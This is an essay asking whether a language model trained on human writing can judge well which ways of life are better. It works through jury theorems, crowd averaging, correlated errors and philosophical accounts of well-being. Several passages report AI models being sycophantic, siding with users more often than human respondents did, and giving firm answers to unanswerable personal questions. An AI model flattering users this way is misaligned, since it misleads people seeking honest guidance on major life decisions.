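# Does Training on Human Text Make a Language Model Reliable About What Makes Lives Go Well?

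## What is being asked, and how a model comes to judge ways of life

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models with a conversational interface. Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city. The job pays much more than her current one, but the hours are longer and she would live several hours from nearly all her friends. She describes this to a chatbot and asks whether to accept, and it replies that, on balance, she should stay where she is.

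That reply is a verdict, meaning a model's statement that one way of life, or one option in life, is better than another. The model was trained on the writing of a great many people, some of whom faced the same choice or watched a friend face it. Whether their pooled experience makes the reply more trustworthy than one friend's opinion depends on what training does with their writing and on what the reply means.

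### How many people ask

Questions like hers are common, though estimates of how common depend heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. About 6% qualified, some 38,000 conversations. Careers accounted for 26% of these (nearly ten thousand), just behind health at 27%, and Anthropic's opening example is "whether to take the job".

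About 15% of ChatGPT conversations reportedly seek life advice, almost half of them about conflicts with other people. The figure comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the document, and that the figure doesn't show how many separate users ask or whether they act on the replies. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a much lower share in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where only 92 of 10,000 requests (0.9%) sought advice. That count covered only the user's opening message and was conservative by design. In 23 of the 92, the user's own values conflicted, as they do for the woman with the job offer.

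In "The Rise of AI Companions", Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes by May 2026. Of those, 39% had used it to think about their career or education, and 31% to think about major family matters such as whether to have children or where to live. So roughly one in ten online American adults had talked over their career or education with a chatbot.

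The habit also seems to be growing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) classified 68,000 prompts from public usage data and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated models as authorities on subjective personal questions, younger users more than older ones. They also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who tended to underestimate how often they treated models this way and were often unhappy to find out.

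*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial of advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About three quarters of participants said they followed the advice, but the trial found no lasting gain in well-being over a control group. A model with poor judgment can mislead far more people than a friend can, because it gives similar advice to everyone who asks. Cheng and colleagues worry that this will make people's decisions more alike. So an assistant that steers its users toward better lives needs trustworthy judgment.

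An assistant designed never to steer its users would still need judgment about what matters. Cheng and colleagues distinguish using a model as a "decision-maker", which supplies the choice, from using it as a "strategist", which sets out options for the user to weigh. The second use seems safer, but a list of considerations that puts salary first and leaves out friendship already favors some choices over others.

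### How a verdict arises

The first stage of building a model is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that piece.

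Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 texts in the training data describe an offer like hers in identical words, and that 70 of them continue with "take it" and 30 with "stay". If the model gives "take it" the probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. The model thus learns how often people wrote each continuation, and the penalty does not depend on whether the advice is good. Real training data rarely contain the same situation twice, so the model has to generalise from similar texts, but it is still trained to predict what a writer would put next.

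That 0.7 is not the result of a poll, because no step in producing it counts votes. Someone who posts career advice every day contributes hundreds of texts, while the many people who never write about their jobs contribute none. Some of the texts are fiction, advertising or sarcasm. The writers were discussing their own cousins and cities, and none of them had heard her question.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, human or machine ratings, and task rewards. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a text in the voice of a recruiter, a worried parent or an anonymous forum poster. Post-training selects one manner from this range and a set of preferred answers.

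Anthropic found that its models were sycophantic, meaning they agreed excessively with the user, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. It therefore constructed artificial relationship scenarios, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's constitution, a document on how the model should behave. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic on relationship questions half as often as its predecessor, although Anthropic cautions that it cannot say how much of the drop came from the new data. Nobody in this procedure checked how any relationship turned out. Human raters, where companies use them, similarly judge replies without seeing what happens in the user's life afterward.

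The last influence is the conversation. A model's probabilities depend on everything the user has typed, so her wording affects the reply. "Should I uproot my life for money?" and "Am I turning down a promotion out of fear?" resemble different bodies of writing. Chatbots also usually pick each next piece of text partly at random, so a model with a 70 percent chance of giving one answer and a 30 percent chance of giving the other will give different answers to some users who type the same words.

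What she types afterwards also matters. In Anthropic's data, sycophantic behaviour appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the rest. A Stanford study in *Science*, summarised in Mediafax's *Și-a căutat iubirea cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale*, tested 11 models on conflicts between people and found that they endorsed the user's side 49% more often than human respondents did. If she sounds as though she has already decided to go, that alone may change the model's verdict.

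She has also left out a lot, including whether she has debts, whether she enjoys long hours, and whether she sees those friends every week or twice a year. Cheng and colleagues note that models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill such gaps themselves and commit to an answer.

### Three claims in one answer

"You should stay" can mean three different things. It may mean that most people would prefer to stay if they had this offer, which a survey could settle, at least for a given population. It may mean that staying will leave her more satisfied with her life. Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. Checking this claim would require following similar people, some who took such offers and some who declined them. Or it may mean that staying is the more worthwhile life. No survey can settle this by itself, because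 one first needs a view of what makes a life good.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Most people might choose the money and rate their lives lower two years later. Or she might be fully satisfied in the new city and still have lost something that mattered, because close friendship is part of a good life whether or not she misses it. A model that always predicted the popular choice correctly could still be wrong about the other two.

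Whether a judgment about the better life is correct depends on what well-being is, that is, what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three kinds. On hedonist accounts, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so the verdict is right if staying would give her the better balance over the years. On desire-based accounts, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed, so the verdict is right if staying better serves her own desires. Other people's preferences count only as evidence of hers. On objective-list accounts, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, so the verdict is right if staying gives her more of what really belongs on the list. This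 may be hard to determine, since the new job could bring more achievement but less friendship.

"Worthwhile" can also cover more than a person's own well-being. The better-paid job might be worth doing even if it made her own life go somewhat worse, for example because it was at a hospital short of staff.

Cheng and colleagues describe questions of this kind as having no universally agreed-upon ground truth. That is plainly so, but a lack of agreement doesn't settle whether there is a fact. Hedonists hold that there is a fact about which job would bring her the better balance of pleasure over pain, even though nobody will ever measure it. Someone who thinks there are no facts about which lives are worthwhile should conclude that a model cannot be reliable about the third claim, though it might still be reliable about the other two.

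### What reliability means

A judge is reliable about a kind of question if it tends to answer such questions correctly. On yes-or-no questions, it has to do better than a coin flip, which is right half the time. Psychologists often use "reliable" to mean repeatable, but a model that advised everyone to stay put would be perfectly repeatable and might be wrong most of the time.

Neither confidence nor a persuasive manner shows that a model's advice is right. According to Infobae, the faults listed in OpenAI's internal document include firm answers to questions that nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will come to love the user again. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants faced a real donation decision and discussed it with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. They rated the chatbots more rational,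 trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the conditions.

Popularity is even weaker evidence. Newsday reports that in the Elon University survey, nearly 60% of these users found chatbots very or moderately helpful with personal decisions, and over a third thought chatbots agreed with them too much. People tend to find an adviser who agrees with them helpful, so the first figure is little evidence of how often the advice was right.

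A model's verdict is hard to check because the woman with the job offer will live only one of the two lives and will never learn how the other would have gone. Researchers can compare groups, for example people who took such jobs and similar people who didn't, and check whether the model's verdicts match the averages. This works for verdicts about satisfaction, but it can't show that the verdict was right for her. For the claim about what is worthwhile, it provides only the facts that an argument would have to start from.

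### Two ways that pooled text could help

The idea that a model inherits the wisdom of the crowd is old for this field. *GPT & The Wisdom Of The Crowd*, an essay from the GPT-3 era by the software agency AE Studio, says that the model "accepts the wisdom of the crowd as fact". The essay offers no measurements and is useful here only as a clear statement of the view. It does not distinguish between two ways the writing of many people could make a model's judgments more accurate.

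One route is to add up opinions. If each of a thousand people is slightly more likely to be right than wrong about whether such moves go well, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right far more often than any one of them. This result is known as the jury theorem. This route depends on how many people hold each opinion, so a model would have to recover something like a headcount from its training text. If most people share the same mistake, the headcount will reproduce it. AE Studio gives the example of the American South before the Civil War, where a poll of majority opinion would probably have endorsed slavery.

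The other route is to pool the evidence, such as studies that followed workers who relocated, first-hand accounts of loneliness after moving for a promotion, and arguments about how much extra money is worth beyond a certain point. The number of people who hold a view matters much less here. A forum reply that reads "go for it, you only live once" adds almost no evidence, and one careful study could rightly outweigh ten thousand such replies. A model that used its training text this way might reach a correct verdict that most of the writers would have rejected, which it could not do by adding up their opinions.

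Pretraining teaches a model to predict slogans and evidence alike, and slogans are probably far more common. A model may still learn to tell the two apart, because a research report and a forum thread continue in different ways, and predicting each well requires some grasp of the difference. Whether that grasp shapes the reply she gets depends on post-training and on how she phrased the question.

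## What the mathematics of pooled judgment proves

The mathematical theory of pooling opinions dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. For the woman with the job offer, such a question might be whether people who accept offers like hers usually rate their lives higher two years later than similar people who decline. That question has a correct answer even if nobody knows it.

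Several judges vote, and the majority's answer becomes the group's. Condorcet assumed that all the judges have the same competence, meaning the same probability of answering correctly, and that this probability is above one half. He also assumed that the judges are independent, so that one judge's error does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, if groups have an odd number of members to avoid ties, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

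### Why majorities can beat single judges

If three independent judges each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For 25 such judges, adding the probabilities of getting 13 or more correct votes gives 84.6%.

To see why extra judges help, suppose that two more join a group. They can change the result only if it was decided by one vote, so imagine that all the old judges but one have split evenly and the last one decides. The new judges correct a wrong result if the last judge erred and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*², where *p* is competence. They overturn a correct result if the last judge was right and both of them are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger whenever *p* is above one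 half. At 0.6 the two probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, and the difference of 0.048 is the gain in accuracy from one judge (60%) to three (64.8%).

The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. Among a very large number of independent judges with competence 0.6, close to 60% vote correctly, and 60% is a majority. Any competence above one half will do, though a slim edge needs a big crowd. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, consider voters who are right 51% of the time. By the formula they print, a majority of 1,000 such voters is right about 73% of the time and a majority of 10,000 about 97.7%. (The figures in their text, 69% and 99.97%, come from an older source and do not fit the formula.)

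By the same arithmetic, if judges are more often wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. At competence 0.4, a single judge is right 40% of the time and a majority of 25 judges only 15.4%.

Whether the majority is likely to be right therefore depends almost entirely on whether competence is above or below one half, which can't be determined from the votes. Suppose a million independent people answer the question about job offers and 60% of them say that those who move end up more satisfied. Goodin and Estlund point out that, by the law of large numbers, competence must then be close to 0.6 or close to 0.4, but the split doesn't show which. The majority is almost certainly right if competence is 0.6 and almost certainly wrong if it is 0.4.

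They suggest asking which estimate of the voters' reliability is easier to believe. After a 70/30 vote, someone inclined to trust other people will find it hard to accept that the voters are right only 30% of the time rather than 70%, whereas after a 50.1/49.9 vote the two estimates hardly differ. On this approach, larger majorities deserve more trust unless there is reason to suspect bias. But that trust depends on a prior belief about people's reliability, which the vote itself cannot supply. Even a perfect headcount of everything people have written about job moves would not show whether the writers tend to be right about them.

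There is one general argument that competence can't stay below one half for long. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that people who learned they were usually wrong about some kind of question could become competent by reversing their answers. This seems right where people get feedback, but it helps much less with ways of life, because someone who takes a new job never sees how staying in the old one would have gone.

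### When some people write more than others

Real judges differ in competence. Condorcet's limit still holds if the average competence of the group settles at a value above one half, as Dietrich and Spiekermann report, but a larger group then doesn't always do better than a smaller one. If new members are much worse than the old ones, a growing group can end up no better than a coin flip.

For a body of text, the relevant average is taken over the texts, so it depends on who writes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population has two equally large groups. Group A has competence 0.45 on the question about job offers, perhaps because its members have only heard about such moves. Group B, whose members have made such moves, has competence 0.70. If A writes 70% of the texts, mean competence is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.525. If A writes 90%, it is 0.475. The last column below gives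 the chance that the majority of 1,000 independent texts is right.

| Share of text from group A | Mean competence | Majority of 1,000 texts right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.575 | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.525 | about 95% |
| 80% | 0.500 | about 50% |
| 90% | 0.475 | about 5% |

The bottom row requires each member of A to write nine times as much as each member of B. A ballot with one vote per person would then almost always be right, while a count of texts by the same people, with the same opinions, would almost always be wrong.

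Over-representation can also help. If the people who write most about career moves are those who have made several, the training text may reflect better-informed judgments than those of the population. The mathematics shows only that the difference between the text and the population can be large enough to reverse the verdict.

Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the most accurate way to combine independent judges is to weight each one according to competence, rather than count heads. When two answers are equally likely beforehand, a judge with competence *p* gets the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). One judge with competence 0.9 therefore outweighs five judges with competence 0.6 who disagree with her, but not six. Group A, at 0.45, would get a small negative weight, since its opinion is slight evidence for the opposite answer. Weighting by the amount of text has no such justification unless prolific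 writers happen to be competent ones.

### What averaging does to errors

Many beliefs about how to live are about amounts, such as how much a raise adds to life satisfaction. An exact identity links the error of the average of people's guesses to the errors of the individual guesses.

Let *G* be the true amount, *g* any one guess and *m* the average of all the guesses. Each error splits into two parts: *g* − *G* = (*g* − *m*) + (*m* − *G*). Squaring gives (*g* − *m*)² + (*m* − *G*)² + 2(*g* − *m*)(*m* − *G*). Now average this over all the guesses. The last term disappears, because the distances of the guesses from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

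squared error of the average = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses.

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from *m*. It can't be negative, so the squared error of *m* is never larger than the average squared error of the guesses.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. In writing on the wisdom of crowds, it is known as Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. It needs no assumption about people. The guesses need not be independent, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) contains a proof for unequal weights, so the identity also holds when some writers count for more than others.

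Suppose a raise adds 0.2 points to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, and three people guess 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Their average is 0.8, which is 0.6 too high. The squared errors of the guesses are 0.04, 0.36 and 1.00, which average about 0.467, and the variance of the guesses is about 0.107. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 0.36, the squared error of the average guess. Averaging removed the error that came from people disagreeing and left all of the error they had in common.

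If the guesses had been −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, they would have had the same variance and the average would have been exactly right. A shared bias is an error that most judges make in the same direction, and the spread of the guesses doesn't show whether there is one. Asking a million more people who think like the first three would leave the average near 0.8. The person who guessed 0.4 also did better than the average. The identity guarantees that the average's squared error is no larger than the mean squared error of the individual guesses, but not that the average beats most people.

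When guesses become more diverse, their average squared error generally rises too, so the minus sign does not show that more diversity makes their average more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the variance of the guesses rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of their average becomes more than forty times larger.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, tested pooled judgment on almost 10,000 sets of forecasts that professional economists had made for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Where the forecasters disagreed more, their average tended to be further off. The average beat every individual forecaster in under 2% of cases and beat most of them in under 70%. In one case it was worse than about 85% of the individuals. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters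 whose errors scattered evenly around the truth, the average beat most individuals almost every time.

By the law of large numbers, the mean of many independent guesses approaches the truth if the guesses are right on average, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the requirement that they be right on average "suspicious". Reia and Fontanari remark that an unbiased guesser is the ultimate expert, since guesses can centre on the true value only if the guesser somehow has access to it. Their data come from economists, who find out within about a year how wrong they were. People who write about moving for money get much less correction, so I would not expect their guesses to be less biased.

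### How many voices a crowd is worth

Judges can also share errors that vary from question to question, with most estimating too high on one and too low on another. The correlation *r* measures this sharing. It is 0 if knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all judges err identically.

Suppose *n* judges make errors with the same variance *s*², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *k* independent judges it would be *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of voices, which is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as the group:

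effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.1, ten judges count as 5.3 independent ones, a hundred as 9.2 and a million as almost ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges are added. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion for forecasts and other estimates, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. The formula also applies to machines. Kohli (2026) uses it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to show that nine language models counted as about two.

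A correlation of 0.1 may well be too low for people who grew up with the same films, proverbs and career advice. Nobody has measured *r* for all writing about how to live, so the figure of ten is an illustration. But the formula shows that the size of a corpus is a poor guide to how much independent judgment it contains.

The effective number concerns the variance of an average. For majority votes it is only a guide to intuition, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how accurate a majority will be. An invented example shows how far off it can be. Suppose that judges are right 60% of the time overall, that their competence varies with the question, and that their judgments on any given question are independent. In each row of the table, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.1.

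| Competence on different questions | Very large majority right |
|---|---|
| 0.755 on half, 0.445 on half | 50% |
| 0.66 on 87%, 0.20 on 13% | 87% |
| 0.54 on 87%, 1.00 on 13% | 100% |

Ten independent judges with competence 0.6 would reach a correct majority about three times in four, which matches none of the rows. In the top row, a million judges do worse than one, because a single judge is right 60% of the time, while the majority is right only on the half of the questions where competence is above one half.

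### Competence and independence pull against each other

Judges who never speak to each other can still not be independent, because they have read the same things. Holding the common influences fixed is one way to restore independence. Among people who absorbed the same stories about ambition, one person's mistake gives no further clue to another's, because the stories already explain what their mistakes have in common.

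Dietrich and Spiekermann show that once the influences are fixed, the theorem requires people to be right more often than not *given those influences*, and they won't be where the influences mislead. The chapter's example is an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Given the recording, the jurors may err independently, but nearly all of them will err. If one averages over all trials instead, most of which have reliable evidence, the jurors are competent again, but their mistakes are no longer independent because they cluster in the trials with misleading evidence. Competence and independence can each be made plausible, but hardly ever both together.

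The difficulty is different for a single question. In a footnote to the preprint of *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) consider holding fixed the one problem that the group faces. It is then reasonable to assume that the judges are independent, but their competence is unknown, because nobody knows whether the circumstances of this problem are misleading. The woman with the job offer is in that position. Even if people are right about most things, popular wisdom about moving for money may be one of the exceptions.

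A more modest theorem still holds if judges are independent given the common influences on them. Their competence can fall below one half on some questions, provided that competence of 0.55 is at least as common as 0.45, competence of 0.7 at least as common as 0.3, and so on for every such pair. Larger groups then do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit below certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit as the probability that the common influences favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. If judges have competence 0.7 on 70% of questions and 0.3 on the rest, one judge is right 58% of the time, and a group's accuracy approaches 70% as it grows.

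An exception would arise if every new judge brought fresh evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. First-hand accounts of moving for a job come closer to this than opinions about moving do, which is a reason to value them more. But the encyclopedia notes that something about the patient could distort every test at once. Accounts of past choices would likewise all be distorted in the same direction if people tend to speak well of decisions they can't undo.

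### When agreement should worry us

Fallible judges who decide independently should sometimes disagree. If each has a 70% chance of being right on a question, about 30% of a large crowd should get it wrong, and a crowd that votes 98 to 2 is probably not judging independently. One example is the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which opened the way to war in Vietnam. The US Senate passed it by 88 votes to 2, or about 98% to 2%. Goodin and Estlund, who give this example, do not believe that senators were either 98% or only 2% likely to be right on such a matter, and conclude that most were relying on one biased source, President Johnson.

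Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how quickly agreement can lose its value as evidence. In their model of a police line-up, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. Before anyone testifies, guilt and innocence are equally likely. One line-up in a hundred is badly run, and in those each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

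The probability of guilt rises to about 94% after three identifications in a row, then falls to about 59% after ten. Ten witnesses who each have a 52% chance of picking a guilty man will very rarely all pick him, but in a biased line-up all ten pick the suspect about a third of the time. A long unanimous run is therefore mostly evidence that the line-up was biased. If the chance of a biased line-up is 1%, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit him.

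The result depends on the details. In a related example about laboratory tests of whether a Roman-era pot was made in Britain or Italy, Gunn and colleagues note that if the faulty process still responds a little to the truth, confidence falls for a while and then rises again as evidence accumulates. Agreement is also no reason to suspect a common error when a question is so easy that nearly everyone gets it right independently, such as whether chronic pain makes life worse. It is suspicious when the question is hard enough that honest judges should sometimes get it wrong. Whether a large raise is worth losing one's friends for seems hard in this way, so if nearly every text gave the same advice, a common source would be a likelier explanation than nearly universal insight.

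### A training corpus is not a jury

The theorems describe judges who each cast one vote on one question under a fixed rule. A corpus differs from this in several ways, some more damaging than others.

Copying is one of the most damaging kinds of dependence between judges. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a model in which every judge follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty only if the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is each judge's chance of being right alone. At *p* = 0.6, this threshold is one in six. Above it, whenever the leader is wrong, fewer than half of the others are right, so the majority is wrong too. If the leader is also right 60% of the time, so is the majority of a million texts. Deleting duplicate pages from a corpus would not solve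 this, because a paraphrase passes on the copied judgment just as well.

Quotation causes a different problem. An article that quotes a slogan about chasing money in order to attack it adds another occurrence of the slogan to the corpus. A reader can tell that the writer rejects the slogan, but simply counting phrases would treat the quotation as support, and a model has to learn from context whether the writer agrees.

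Unequal output reduces the effective number of writers even when prolific writers are no worse than others. If each writer's weight *w* is their share of the text, and writers err independently, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of all the *w*². If 1% of a million writers produce half the text, the million count as about 40,000 writers of equal output. That is still a large number, and the loss is small compared with that from a correlation of 0.1 between writers' errors. The greater danger, shown in the table of groups A and B, is that the prolific writers may be less competent.

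Writers also answer different questions. People who describe their own moves mostly report what was good for them, which may be bad for someone else. Even if every report is correct, the majority shows only which choice suits most people. If 70% of people are happier staying near their friends and the woman is among the other 30%, the majority view will mislead her.

Life decisions also usually have more than two options. She could accept, decline, negotiate to work remotely, or go for a year and come back. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that as a group grows, its chance of being right still approaches certainty with any number of options, provided that each judge is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Doing better than a random pick is not enough. In an example from Goodin and Estlund, voters choose the right option out of four with probability 0.3, which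 is better than one in four, but choose one particular wrong option with probability 0.4, so the wrong option wins in a large electorate.

Majority views on connected questions can contradict each other. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, gives an example about air pollution that carries over to the job offer. Suppose the writers fall into three equal groups. The first believes that she would lose close friendships by moving, that she should decline if so, and therefore that she should decline. The second agrees that she would lose the friendships but doesn't think that is a reason to decline, so it believes she should accept. The third believes that losing them would be a reason to decline but that she won't lose them, so she should accept. Each group is consistent. Yet two thirds believe that she would lose the friendships, two thirds that she should decline if so, and two thirds that she should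 accept. A model that followed the majority on each point would give advice that contradicts its own reasons, and its verdict would depend on which question she asked.

Finally, pretraining trains a language model to match the proportions in its text, not to pick the majority answer. If 60% of the relevant writers give the correct answer, a model that has learned this perfectly gives that answer a probability of 0.6. If it samples its reply from those probabilities, it is right 60% of the time, no better than asking one writer at random. Condorcet's gain appears only if something makes the model consistently give the majority answer, such as a chatbot always choosing the most likely reply. At competence 0.4, the same step reduces the chance of being right from 40% to almost zero.

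A model that reproduced the three guesses about the raise in proportion would lose the benefit of averaging in the same way. It would state 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2, each a third of the time. Its expected squared error would be 0.467, the average for the individual guesses, while the mean of the guesses would have a squared error of 0.36.

A model might also do better than any vote by giving more weight to writers who are likely to be right. Pretraining may teach it to recognise such writers, but the training penalty doesn't favour their answers over anyone else's. Post-training can reward correct answers directly, but only where someone can check them, and checking a verdict on a way of life would take years.

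## Philosophical arguments about whether the many can know what a good life is

As Dietrich and Spiekermann state it, Condorcet's theorem assumes that one of two options is better in an "objective, voter-independent sense". That is plainly true when a jury decides whether a defendant committed a crime, but it may not be true when people decide whether a life near old friends is better than a richer life far away from them. Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with politics, where voters have to settle questions of value as well as fact.

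### A dilemma about moral facts

Epistemic democrats defend democracy on the ground that it tends to reach correct decisions. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, rest much of their case on the jury theorem. They think the theorem works with any of three accounts of what makes a political decision correct. Moral realists hold that there are facts about what is valuable that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Conventionalists hold that the norms a community accepts fix the facts for that community. Majoritarians hold that the correct decision is whichever is correct from the majority's point of view.

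Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, argues that the theorem fails on all three accounts. If moral facts do not depend on opinion, they should not change from year to year or differ between countries. Parliaments have hundreds of members, so if the members met the theorem's conditions, nearly every parliament would find the right answer, and parliaments would nearly always agree. But some have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and majorities within a country often reverse themselves. He concludes that either legislators are no better than random at tracking moral facts or some other condition of the theorem fails.

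If convention or the majority fixes the facts, legislators can easily be competent, because they can learn from opinion polls what most people think. But the theorem also requires sincerity, meaning that each voter votes for what they believe is the correct answer. On these accounts, the correct answer is whatever prevailing norms or the majority favour. Many legislators instead vote for what they take to be the national interest, or follow their conscience or their party. Since they are not all voting on the same question, the theorem does not apply to their votes.

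Goodin and Spiekermann think the competence condition is easy to meet, because voters only have to do slightly better than a coin toss and it is hard to see how people in general could do worse. Schamberger replies that prejudices such as racism and sexism can push voters toward the wrong answer on many related questions at once. Goodin and Spiekermann hope that a wide franchise reduces the influence of such biases. That would help if the biases ran in opposite directions, which would have to be checked case by case. Some epistemic democrats do not rely on Condorcet's theorem at all. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, defends an epistemic view of democracy but sees "fatal" obstacles to relying on the theorem.

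A defender could also say that moral facts depend on circumstances, so opposite laws might each be right where they apply. Schamberger answers with a thought experiment in which British and American legislators swap parliaments and settle permanently in each other's countries. He expects the British to raise American spending on health care and cut military spending, and the Americans to move British policy the other way. If so, the legislators' own views explain most of the difference between the two countries' laws. His prediction is a guess, though a plausible one.

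His argument from disagreement counts heavily against the idea that large majorities are nearly infallible, but it is compatible with voters being right more often than not. In the earlier example of common influences that sometimes mislead, one judge was right 58% of the time and a very large group 70% of the time. Two parliaments like that group, with separate influences, would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions and contradict each other on the other 42%. Parliaments can therefore disagree often even if their voters are right more than half the time on average, as long as the voters in each place are not independent.

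*Does this democracy work* (2025) argues that judging whether voters and voting procedures are good at tracking truths about justice is as difficult as judging their decisions. Anyone who trusts a crowd's verdict because the crowd seems well informed and diverse needs some evidence that those qualities lead to correct verdicts, and that evidence would have to include verdicts already known to be correct.

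### From moral facts to what is good for a person

The dilemma changes when the question is what is good for one person. A realist about well-being need not think that everyone should live alike. On a hedonist account, for example, the better job for the woman may be the worse one for her neighbour. Two writers who give opposite accounts of moving for money may both be right about themselves, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of incompetence than disagreement among parliaments about euthanasia. People also feel their own loneliness or boredom, but they do not feel moral facts that hold independently of all attitudes in this way. It is therefore easier to believe that people do better than chance when they judge how a way of life felt to them than when they judge whether a law is just.

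But the writers are then no longer voting on one question. Schamberger mentions Nicholas Miller's 1986 variant of the theorem, in which each voter tries to pick the option that serves their own interests. The majority's choice then shows which option suits more people, provided that the people suited to each option are about equally good at recognising their interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people would be better off staying near their friends and 40% would be better off moving. If everyone has a 70% chance of recognising which option suits them, the share choosing to stay is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, and the majority is right about what suits most people. Now suppose that those who should move recognise it 90% of the time, because a salary is easy to see, and those who should stay recognise it only 55% of the time, because friendships fade slowly. The share choosing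 to stay is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 37%, so the majority favours moving, which suits fewer people, even though both groups do better than chance.

The sincerity problem shrinks if the question is only what most people would prefer. A legislator who follows conscience is not answering a question about majority opinion, but a writer who says what he would choose for himself is giving the right kind of evidence. Ordinary insincerity remains a problem, because people who write about their lives in public may also be advertising something, consoling a friend or defending a decision they cannot undo.

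The realist faces almost the same difficulty again with the claim about which life is more worthwhile. If close friendship belongs on an objective list of goods, it belongs there in every country and century. Then either the cultures that have ranked it below piety, honour or family duty were mistaken, or the list allows several quite different lives to be equally good. If the list does allow this, there may be no single correct answer for a crowd to find.

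### The many judging together

In the *Politics* (book III, chapter 11), Aristotle gives an older argument for trusting the many. He suggests that many people, none of them outstanding, may judge better together than a few excellent men, much as a dinner with many contributors can be better than one that a single host pays for. He thinks the many judge music and poetry well because different people notice different parts, and together they notice the whole. His argument therefore does not depend on votes about a single question. He adds that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges the meal better than the cook.

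The idea that people can pool partial knowledge fits a large body of writing about life better than the jury theorem does. When the choice is whether to move away for a better-paid job, one writer knows what the first winter in a strange city is like, another what a higher salary does for a family in debt, and a third how friendships survive at a distance. None of them has to be right about the whole choice, and they need not be independent in the theorem's sense, as long as they contribute different knowledge.

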